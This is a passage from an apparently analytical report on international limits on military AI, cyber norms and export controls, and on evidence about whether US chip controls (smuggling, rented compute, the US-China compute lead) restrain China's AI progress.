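Armed forces also use AI to sort intelligence, plan operations and recommend targets. In 2023 the United States issued a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which covers all of these uses. Governments that endorse it agree to follow international law, test systems throughout their service life, train the people who operate them, and have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences. They also agree to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration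 by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is not legally binding, and no organisation checks whether the endorsing states comply.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began, have produced similar promises, but support from the great powers has shrunk.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing it | United States | China |
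|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, later 45 | No | No |

The A Coruña document contains 20 principles. Its signatories affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encourage clear chains of command, and agree to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security" (Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed immediately. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 signatories, including Ukraine, which is using AI-powered weapons in war, and Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons.

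The organisers wanted to move from principles to practice, and the document, REAIM (2026), invites governments, industry and others to take the first steps. But without the United States and China, it cannot restrain the two countries whose rivalry causes the most concern. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, says it is unclear whether there will be another summit.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one specific limit, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement rather than a treaty, and Biden has since left office, so its force depends on whether the US and Chinese governments still want to honour it.

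Britain, France and the United States had made a broader promise in 2022, to keep people in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The difference could matter in a crisis because warning systems inform those decisions, and in 1983 the Soviet system reported missiles that did not exist. A fully automated warning system would appear to break the 2022 promise but would be compatible with the Lima statement as long as a person still decided whether to launch.

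### Conduct in cyberspace

In 2015 government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven norms for cyberspace. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them, but they are voluntary.

Three of the norms describe things states should not do. A state should not knowingly let others use its territory for unlawful cyber operations. It should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public if doing so would violate its obligations under international law. It should not attack another country's computer emergency response teams, which help contain and repair breaches, or use its own teams to attack others.

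Under the other eight norms, states should:

- cooperate to make networks more secure
- consider all the relevant information before blaming anyone for an incident
- help each other to pursue terrorists and criminals
- respect human rights online
- protect their own critical infrastructure
- respond to requests for help from states under attack
- protect supply chains and prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions
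- encourage the responsible reporting of software flaws.

The norm on reporting flaws allows both American and Chinese practices. The United States can encourage companies to report flaws while keeping some that it knows about secret, and China can describe its 48-hour rule as responsible reporting to the state. The norm on infrastructure is more precise, but it adds little to existing law because it forbids only damage that is already unlawful.

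In July 2025 governments agreed to set up a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, to continue this work. It replaced a series of temporary working groups and held its first meetings in 2026. It decides by consensus, but its members disagree about what should come next. Russia wants a binding treaty on information security. The United States and its allies have preferred to apply existing law and the eleven norms, partly because they suspect that Russia would use a treaty to justify censorship.

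Microsoft proposed firmer rules in February 2017. Brad Smith, its president, called for a Digital Geneva Convention under which governments would promise not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure. Governments would also report software flaws to the makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. Any cyberweapons they developed would have to be limited, precise and impossible to reuse. An independent organisation, modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would investigate attacks and publish evidence of who was responsible.

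WannaCry spread three months later and illustrated the problem. But the proposal would have required intelligence agencies to give up one of their most useful methods and would have protected Microsoft's own business. No treaty followed. France's 2018 Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace adopted some of the milder ideas as voluntary principles. Many governments and companies joined it, though not China or Russia.

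Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with companies that sell hacking tools. The best known is Israel's NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware can take over a phone. In April 2025 more than 20 states endorsed a voluntary code of practice. They agreed to regulate these companies, supervise their own agencies' use of such tools, and use their buying power to favour responsible sellers. The code allows police and intelligence services to keep using the tools lawfully. Israel, one of the industry's main centres, did not endorse it.

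### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement deals with supply. Each year its members propose changes to two lists, one of weapons and one of dual-use items, and their technical experts discuss the proposals in Vienna. A plenary meeting, normally in December, adopts the changes that no member opposes. The members then write the lists into their own laws.

A dual-use item should be important for developing, producing or improving military capabilities. The experts also consider whether countries outside the arrangement supply it, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether they can specify it clearly and objectively. An advanced AI chip does fairly well on the last criterion because its performance is measurable. An open-weight model would do poorly on the first two because Chinese companies publish such models and anyone can copy them.

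Each government still decides for itself whether to license a sale. Members tell each other about certain refusals, and about some sales they approve after another member has refused a similar one. The arrangement is not a treaty, and a member that undercuts another faces complaints rather than a legal penalty.

Agreement by consensus can be slow, and mistakes take time to correct. Members added "intrusion software" to the dual-use list in 2013. Security researchers objected that the wording could stop them from sharing information across borders about security flaws. Members did not agree on clearer exemptions until 2017. Russia's membership now makes additions even harder. In 2024 the United States and several partners introduced matching national controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment without waiting for the full group to agree.

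Wassenaar's members declared at the outset that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". A ban on selling AI chips specifically to China is hard to reconcile with that principle. But Wassenaar sets only a common minimum for controls, so members can impose stricter ones.

### The WTO's security exception

The strongest existing limit on technology denial is in trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally forbids members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to ban or ration exports to each other. Article XXI exempts any action that a government "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must concern nuclear materials, concern trade in arms or in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, or be taken during war or another "emergency in international relations".

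The United States has long argued that each government alone may judge whether it meets these conditions, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel examining Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian transit held that WTO panels could review whether an emergency existed, and concluded that one did. In 2022 panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding that the tensions the United States cited were not serious enough.

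China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022 but has not obtained a ruling. The United States could defend the controls by arguing that chips sold to Chinese companies indirectly supply the armed forces. This argument is more convincing for a company with military contracts than for an online shop. The United States could also argue that tension over Taiwan amounts to an emergency. A panel might accept that, but after the steel decision the United States could not count on it.

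Even a Chinese victory would probably change little. The rule is legally binding, but China cannot force the United States to comply. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved, as the United States did over steel.

### Sorting policies before fighting over them

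Rodrik and Walt, an economist and a political scientist at Harvard, propose a more flexible way to limit economic and technological warfare in *How to Build a Better Order* (2022). Rival governments would sort disputed policies into four categories. They would prohibit some and negotiate over others. Where they could not agree, each could act independently, as long as its response was proportionate to the harm and not intended to punish or weaken the other side. They would handle the remaining policies multilaterally.

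Their main economic candidates for a ban are "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies, which benefit one country only by harming others. Using monopoly power to raise prices for foreigners is a standard example. A research subsidy may also hurt foreign competitors, but its benefits do not depend on their losses.

If the United States banned the sale of all advanced AI chips to China and the two governments agreed to discuss the ban in this way, they would probably have to divide it into parts.

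| Category | Part of the chip ban that might belong there |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Restrictions meant to hold back China's civilian economy or to profit from a monopoly |
| Negotiated | Sales to civilian data centres, in return for inspections or reliable supplies of rare earths |
| Independent | Refusal to sell to weapons laboratories and companies that supply the armed forces |
| Multilateral | Rules for Malaysian data centres, Dutch chip-making machines and chips made in Taiwan |

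Alekseev and Lin's model helps to separate the part of an export tax that protects a country from the part that only earns it money. In the earlier chip example, about half of the best export tax was a monopolist's mark-up. Under Rodrik and Walt's scheme, a government would have to give up the mark-up but could defend the rest as an independent measure. The US government's 25 per cent charge on H200 sales is questionable by the same test, because it raises money but does not stop an approved buyer from helping the Chinese army.

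Measures aimed at military power are harder to classify, because one state's security often depends on another's weakness. Refusing chips to a Chinese missile laboratory helps the United States only by making China's missiles worse, so a strict reading would prohibit the refusal as beggar-thy-neighbour. The scheme makes sense here only if governments treat protection against a specific military danger as legitimate. They would then have to ask whether a narrower measure could achieve it.

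Whether a technology restriction is proportionate depends partly on its aim. In September 2022, three weeks before the first broad chip controls, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the country had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and some other technologies. A measure with that aim has no obvious limit, so it is hard to call proportionate. American officials could reply that AI has so many military uses that only a large lead is safe.

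Rodrik and Walt do not expect rivals to agree on the categories at first. They think the discussion itself would be useful because each government would have to explain what a policy is for and could learn which parts the other objects to most. That might ease the security dilemma, unless one of them wanted supremacy and was willing to hide it.

No government has adopted the scheme. Its closest precursor was a 2019 joint statement by 37 American and Chinese scholars, including Rodrik, which applied similar categories to trade. The American and Chinese governments have sometimes bargained much as they would under the scheme. In late 2025, for example, the United States suspended an expansion of its Entity List rules for a year while China suspended new controls on rare earths. But they made that deal under pressure from each other's threats, and had no common principle for deciding which measures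 were legitimate.

### Other limits on economic coercion

The General Assembly's 1974 Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States is broader. Article 32 would bar a state from using economic measures to force another to give up its sovereign rights. The charter is not binding, the United States voted against it, and governments still use sanctions widely.

In 2023 the European Union adopted the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a binding law for its own members. It applies when a foreign government restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The EU first investigates and seeks talks, and can then respond with tariffs, limits on investment or exclusion from public contracts. For example, it would be coercion if the United States cut off Europe's AI chips until Europe changed its digital taxes. The law would probably not apply if the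 United States withheld the chips over security concerns and made no demand.

Researchers at the International Monetary Fund suggested "guardrails" in *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (2023). Governments would consult each other about the wider effects of unilateral measures and keep "safe corridors" open for essentials such as food and medicine. These corridors resemble the protection that the laws of war give civilians, but they would not protect trade in AI chips unless governments counted some civilian computing as essential.

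China's Global AI Governance Initiative, also from 2023, opposes the use of "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain. Its wording would rule out American chip bans. It also seems inconsistent with China's own restrictions on rare earths, which chipmakers and many other manufacturers need.

### Limits on developing AI

Some people want to limit AI before it has any military use. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including leading AI scientists, but it leaves governments to define superintelligence and decide how to enforce the ban.

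Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, have drafted more detailed terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The ban's threshold is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order, so the ban would rule out new models on the scale of today's leading ones. Owners of more than about 16 advanced chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Members would also restrict research that could make powerful AI possible with less computing power.

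Such a cap would deny the benefits of better models to civilian users as well as the armed forces. A rule on the pace of development would do less harm. For example, Gan's proposed common limit on research spending would delay the most powerful systems without forbidding them. However, governments would have to agree on what counts as AI research and how to treat companies that start from different positions. No binding international agreement currently limits the speed or scale of AI development.

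The official initiatives of November 2026 are much milder. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

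Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The proposal has no agreed text yet. The UN's scientific panel and annual dialogue on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, cover only non-military uses. The new framework would have to go beyond that mandate to restrain armed forces.

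On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" to keep humans in control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain plans to pursue it while chairing the G20 in 2027. Because the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, the compact could reach governments that the Paris Call did not, but it will be difficult to agree on anything demanding.

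American support is uncertain. In September 2025 a senior White House official, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later, the White House signed an accord with six AI companies, but the accord is domestic and does not restrict the government's own use of AI.

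### What the rules leave uncovered

Most of these rules concern conflict that states fight with technology, and very few limit attempts to deny it to a rival.

| Rules or proposal | Gap for conflict fought with the technology | Gap for conflict waged by denying it |
|---|---|---|
| CCW text on autonomous weapons | Software that recommends targets to people | Not covered |
| Political Declaration and REAIM | States that did not sign, and the scale of military use | Not covered |
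| Lima statement | Everything except the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered |
| UN cyber norms | Most spying, and software planted for later use | Not covered |
| Digital Geneva Convention | Attacks on purely military networks | Not covered |
| Pall Mall code | Hacking tools that governments build themselves | Not covered |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | What buyers do with items they already have | Members may deny as much as they like |
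| WTO law | Not covered | Restrictions with an accepted security reason, and losing governments that appeal |
| Rodrik and Walt's scheme | No specific terms for AI or cyberweapons | Measures that governments consider proportionate |
| Caps on AI development | Military use of existing models | Chip bans against countries outside the agreement |

The agreements do not cover most of the military uses of dual-use technology that are already common. Maven would remain outside the CCW's definition as long as a person approved each target, even if that person had only seconds to look. A government that buys phone locations to find enemy soldiers has not hacked anything, so the UN norms barely apply. Adversaries could also keep collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later, because none of the agreements forbids ordinary espionage.

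Proposed limits can also conflict. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, suggests that states could deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, for example with cyberattacks on data centres. Such threats might slow AI development without a treaty, but they would encourage the kind of attack that the Digital Geneva Convention was meant to prevent.

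A cap on AI development would similarly depend on technology denial. If the United States and China agreed to stop large training runs, they would have to keep advanced chips from any country that refused to join, or a company there could overtake them. The agreement would therefore include the export controls that China now opposes, and Beijing would help enforce them.

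## Do controls keep the technology from rivals?

Much of the case for protective intervention depends on chip controls that work, as would a joint cap on AI development. Controls on China could work in the sense of keeping chips out of the country, slowing its progress in AI, or leaving its armed forces weaker than they would otherwise be. Keeping chips out achieves little if Chinese developers can build the same models another way, and slower progress in AI does not necessarily make the armed forces weaker.

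There is plenty of evidence about where chips go, though estimates of the totals vary widely. There is also plenty of evidence about how far China trails, but it rarely shows how much of the gap controls have caused. Almost nothing measures the effect of controls on Chinese military power.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling seems to be a large business. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) jointly reported that 17 people had been charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". Prosecutions cover only what investigators have found, so analysts estimate the rest from trade statistics.

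In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity, about the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors. Their public evidence is a mismatch in customs data. The server imports from Taiwan that China records are worth 75 times the server exports to China that Taiwan records.

Taiwan records where a server is shipped, while China records where it was made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and an import from Taiwan in China's. The difference shows that servers reach China indirectly, but not that they are restricted, because the customs category also includes ordinary servers.

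Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the servers contain AI chips because those on the Indonesian and Malaysian routes cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers. They value the suspicious trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more for 2026. The reasoning is sensible, but their company, SemiAnalysis, sells this kind of data, and the total in gigawatts also relies on private sources. Some of the Taiwanese-made servers in China's figures may contain H200 chips that Washington had licensed.

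### The Megaspeed case

Enforcement can be slow even when officials have a suspect. Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it. The Justice Department then took over the case.

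The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. It listed six other companies at the same time, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, which belongs to Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary.

The listing does not establish that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the official notice refers only to a "significant risk" of diversion. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November. EconoTimes attributes the Commerce Department's pause in its inquiry to a Justice Department request, while Rhodium Group cites reports that the pause followed a call or message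 from Nvidia's chief lawyer.

Investigators also had to consider that Chinese companies could benefit legally by renting Megaspeed's chips. If the chips stayed in Malaysia, the renting itself needed no American licence at the time.

### Rented chips

Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range equivalent to between 670,000 and 9 million Nvidia H100 chips. The upper figure is roughly all the world's rentable capacity that American laboratories don't use, and the true number is probably near the bottom of the range. A simulation by the newsletter ChinaTalk produced an estimate of about 1 million, which would increase the computing power available to China by at least 80 per cent.

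The ban on selling these Nvidia chips to Alibaba and ByteDance has reportedly not stopped either company from training a leading model on them. Alibaba trained Qwen and ByteDance trained Doubao on the chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*.

The Asia Society nonetheless treats renting as evidence that controls work, because the controls are supposed to push Chinese developers towards worse or less convenient options. Tom's Hardware notes that customers who rent may have to share capacity and wait for the operator to install new chips. But inconveniencing developers achieves much less than denying them the chips. Renting matters more because it lets Washington cut off access later, which it cannot do once a chip has been sold.

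The November 2026 rule on rented chips begins to use that advantage, but it is too recent for anyone to measure its effect. It also leaves a gap inside the United States, where Chinese companies may still build data centres and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues observe.

### The lead in computing power

Rhodium Group has estimated how much the choice between two policies could matter by 2030. Under each policy, it compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies.

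In the transactional scenario, President Trump strikes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the US government enforces its limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium runs each scenario twice, with weak and with strong growth in Chinese chip production.

| Policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
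|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would double the American lead in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030, how well Chinese factories perform could matter more than American policy. If they do badly, strict enforcement would more than triple the lead, from 5 times to 17 times, but if they do well, it would raise the lead only from 3 times to 5 times.

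Recent policy has been less consistent than either scenario. Rhodium thinks both would first require closing the smuggling and unregulated rental routes, and that the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two. Fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House would keep the US government from committing fully to either policy, while Beijing continued to build up its own industry.

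Other estimates of the present lead are similar. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, says the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated 31 to one, but it counted only computing power added in 2026 and assumed no chip exports to China and no smuggling. Its figure is an estimate of what perfect enforcement might have achieved in one year.

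Chip sales could narrow the gap quickly. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that exporting as many H200s as the US government allowed would raise China's total processing power more than 250 per cent above its projected level for 2026. Just 280,000 of the chips would give DeepSeek as much computing power as xAI's giant Colossus 2 data centre had in March. Beijing has kept most of the licensed chips out, so China's present shortage is partly its own government's choice.

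### How far Chinese models trail

The American lead is smaller in models than in chips. Wang puts the lead in models at six to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts it at three to six months but expects it to grow to about nine, because in November the US government and American AI companies began closing off smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time.

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It lets a developer benefit from a rival's expensive training without owning the chips the rival used. A chip ban does little to stop it, so American companies have to detect and block the accounts that collect the answers.

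The Chinese developer Moonshot reportedly expects a much larger effect. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say it thinks losing all foreign computing power would double the time between its major releases to a year or more. This is one company's forecast for a total loss, whereas the November rule allows some renting and may allow more under licence. Still, the forecast suggests that Moonshot does not expect domestic chips to fill the gap.

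A lag measured in months may also understate the advantage of having more computing power. Parrack argues that as AI systems do more of the work, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and put more AI workers into its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. Two countries with equally good models could then have very different capabilities. Parrack acknowledges that this advantage would shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power and the United States could not.

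### Whether denial speeds up self-reliance

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company would profit from looser rules, has long argued that controls backfire. In his view, a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has to buy Chinese ones, which gives domestic chipmakers the revenue and experience they need to improve. Washington also loses leverage, because it cannot threaten to withhold chips that China no longer buys.

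There is some evidence that controls push rivals to develop their own technology. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, finds that Chinese chip production sped up as American controls tightened. Chips from Huawei and Cambricon now run some leading models, and developers have begun training a few on Chinese hardware. The Cipher Brief goes further and says that the controls promoted self-reliance, though it concedes that they gave the United States time.

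Chinese production is still small, however. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep the controls, assumed very generously that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall relative to Nvidia's, from 5 per cent in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia would be making more chips and improving them faster. The Hudson Institute, which also favours controls, puts Huawei's real output in 2026 at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips.

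Manufacturing is one reason for the shortfall. The Asia Society reports that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, pays an estimated 40 to 50 per cent more than Taiwan's TSMC to make chips with comparable 5-nanometre technology. The share of SMIC's chips that work is only about a third of TSMC's. Chinese companies also lack the most advanced chip-making machines and other components.

Software is another obstacle. Developers have written much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and have to rewrite and tune it for Huawei's alternative. eWeek reports that Nvidia was still the largest supplier, with a 55 per cent share. Blablová and Rahman, of the research group Epoch AI, found that China's top developers still relied mainly on Nvidia. They also found, however, that Chinese hardware had narrowed the gap on several measures, and Huang has said that "China is right behind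 us".

Production figures alone cannot show whether controls sped up the growth of Chinese chipmaking. China adopted its plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad AI chip controls. Beijing also held back H200s after Washington agreed to sell them, so selling chips does not reliably keep China dependent. Huang could reply that Beijing refused because earlier controls had made it distrust American suppliers.

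Rhodium's scenarios help gauge how much it would matter if controls backfired. In the worst case, strict enforcement would cause Chinese chip production to take off, while a transactional policy would have kept it weak. The American lead in computing power in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, so China's self-reliance would have cancelled the benefit of strict enforcement without leaving the United States relatively worse off. After 2030, though, a large Chinese chip industry would keep growing, and Washington would have lost its leverage over it.

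### What happened to Chinese firms

Patent studies give mixed evidence on how Chinese companies respond to losing American technology. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) used patents from both countries over the first two decades of this century to measure how far each country's inventors had stopped building on the other's work. Where this had happened, China produced more patents, but its firms were less productive and investors valued them less.

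Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) studied companies under American restrictions more directly in *Technological Decoupling?*, a paper for the World Bank. They found that the restrictions damaged the companies' patenting, mainly at firms that had worked with American inventors.

These findings are compatible, because a country can file more patents overall while the companies that lose foreign partners become less inventive. Chinese authorities have also long rewarded companies for filing patents, so a higher count may not mean more useful technology. The results offer little support for the idea that denying technology to rivals makes them stronger. But most of the data predates the 2022 chip controls, and patents are a poor measure of progress in AI models, because developers often publish their methods or keep them secret instead of patenting them.

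The damage is limited partly because companies can find substitutes. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies turned to other suppliers. A company that replaces an American part with a slightly worse Japanese one may lose some quality without losing much output.

### Cheaper training and open models

Chip controls restrict an input to AI, and developers keep finding ways to do more with less of it. Suppose that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every h months, and that one country has g times as much computing power as its rival. If both spend the same share of it on their best model, the rival reaches that ability later by

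delay = h × log₂ g

With h at six months, a sevenfold lead delays the rival by about 17 months and a twelvefold lead by about 22. Strict enforcement of the kind Rhodium describes would therefore add about five months to the delay. Each further doubling of the lead adds only six months. If training costs fell twice as fast, all these delays would halve.

The actual lag of six to nine months is shorter than this simple formula predicts, because Chinese developers can learn from published research and distil American models, while American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. The formula also measures the lag in reaching a fixed level of ability. By the time the rival reaches that level, the leader will have moved on, helped by the same improvements in efficiency. Cheaper training therefore makes it very hard to deny a rival any particular capability for long, but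 does not by itself end the leader's advantage.

Open-weight models weaken the controls more directly. A rival that downloads a finished model does not have to train it, and can adapt it for its own purposes with far fewer chips.

The chips that run a Chinese model on a large scale can be outside China. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. An American or European cloud company can download a Chinese open-weight model and offer it to customers on Nvidia hardware, so Chinese developers gain users around the world without having to buy the chips that serve them.

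### The effect on China's armed forces

The most important question for the security argument is whether controls weaken the Chinese military, and it is also the question with the least evidence. IAPS concludes that nobody can feasibly control who uses H200s in China or what for, so selling them would also help military users whom American rules prohibit. That is a good reason to doubt a licensing system based on buyers' promises, but it does not show how much the chips would improve Chinese weapons.

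Some military uses need few advanced chips. A ban on data-centre chips would barely affect a Chinese drone running a small AI model like those Ukraine uses. Designing weapons, analysing satellite images in bulk or running thousands of AI hacking agents would take more computing power. Armed forces can also claim scarce chips ahead of civilian companies, so a national shortage may affect online shops long before it affects missile laboratories.

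Alekseev and Lin's simulation found only small military effects from trade policy, but it left out innovation, where advanced AI chips may matter most.

Past controls have had mixed results. If the illegal sales by Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg did make Soviet submarines quieter, CoCom's ban had been holding back Soviet propeller-making until then. Russia has got round the controls imposed after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine more easily. The Kyiv School of Economics' *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) found that Russia's imports of goods used on the battlefield were only about 10 per cent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Many of those goods were cheap, common electronics. AI servers should be easier to track because they are expensive and have few makers, but the Malaysian trade suggests that governments have not tracked them well.

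### Separating controls from other causes

Neither the American lead nor the existence of capable Chinese models is enough to show whether controls work. American companies had more money, more chips and a head start before October 2022. European developers can buy Nvidia's best chips freely and also trail the American leaders, so access to chips cannot explain the whole lead. Chinese models, though capable, might have been better or cheaper without the controls.

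A fair test would compare Chinese developers that lose access to foreign chips with similar ones that do not. The November rule allows this comparison because it affects only companies that rent above a certain limit. Researchers could record how often each company released a major model, how capable the models were and what they cost to train, before and after the rule took effect.

Suppose the time between releases grew from six to twelve months at companies that lost their rented chips, and from six to eight months at comparable companies that had never depended on rented chips. The rule would account for about four of the six extra months. The other two would come from something that affected both groups, such as harder research problems or tighter limits on distillation.

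The comparison would be far from perfect, because China has only a handful of leading developers and most of them probably rent far more than the limit. A company small enough to fall below the limit is unlikely to resemble Alibaba. Developers also learn from each other's open-weight models, so a delay at one could slow the rest and make the rule's effect look smaller than it was.

The same method could test the self-reliance argument. Researchers could compare China's output of restricted AI chips with its output of ordinary chips that it could still import freely, before and after each round of controls. Faster growth in the restricted chips would be consistent with the controls having backfired. But Beijing directs its subsidies towards the chips it most fears losing, and demand for AI chips has boomed everywhere, either of which could also explain faster growth. Researchers would therefore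 also need to know how much public money each type of chip received and how production grew in countries that faced no controls.

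## Does one state's intervention provoke another's?

Governments restrict and subsidise dual-use technology far more often than they did a decade ago. People who fear an arms race think each government is reacting to the others. Another possible explanation is that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine frightened many governments at about the same time, which might have led to similar measures even if none had been watching its rivals. One government's restraint could calm its rivals if governments mostly react to each other, but it would change little if they mostly react to the same shocks.

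### Counting interventions

The most detailed count for the largest economies comes from Global Trade Alert, which records changes in trade policy around the world. *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (Martín Espejo, 2026) uses its data to compare China, the European Union and the United States from 2009 to 2024.

To count, a measure must be a concrete government action that meaningfully changes how domestic firms fare relative to foreign ones. A subsidy for selected firms, a rule favouring local suppliers or an export ban can qualify, but a general economic stimulus does not. The measure must also either have a stated motive such as national security, secure supplies or competitiveness, or affect a product on a list of strategic goods.

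The three governments took about 1,100 such actions a year between 2009 and 2019. The number jumped to around 1,800 in 2020 and 2021, and was close to 1,900 a year from 2022 to 2024. These figures measure how often governments intervened but not on what scale, because a small grant programme and a huge one each count as one action.

The reasons governments gave also changed. After 2020, the United States cited national security or geopolitics for more than a third of its measures with a stated motive, and the share rose again in 2023 and 2024. The EU mostly cited climate change in the late 2010s, then shifted towards security of supply. China still cited competitiveness most often, though it mentioned security more than before.

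The figures on motives before 2023 are less certain because a language model trained on measures from 2023 inferred those motives. Governments also have a legal incentive to cite security, since trade law exempts some security measures from its usual rules.

The measures increasingly concern strategic sectors, which include dual-use goods and advanced technology. These sectors accounted for about a third of American subsidy measures between 2009 and 2016 and roughly three-quarters between 2020 and 2022. The EU's share approached three-quarters in 2023 and 2024. China's was already above four-fifths before 2017 and has exceeded 90 per cent since. China's focus on these sectors therefore cannot be a reaction to the American chip controls of 2022. The United States and Europe changed later, so they are more likely to have been reacting to China, although they may also have been copying a policy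 that seemed to work.

### How quickly subsidies follow one another

Martín Espejo also measures the share of subsidies that came within 12 months of another major economy's subsidy for the same product. From 2009 to 2016 this share ranged from one-third to two-thirds, depending on the pair of economies. After 2020 it was often 60 to 80 per cent or more.

In *The return of industrial policy in data*, Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) introduced the underlying dataset and reported early signs of the same pattern. In *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively*, Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues (2026) at the International Monetary Fund warn of an "arms race of subsidies that leaves everyone worse off". The three publications share data and some authors, so they do not confirm each other independently.

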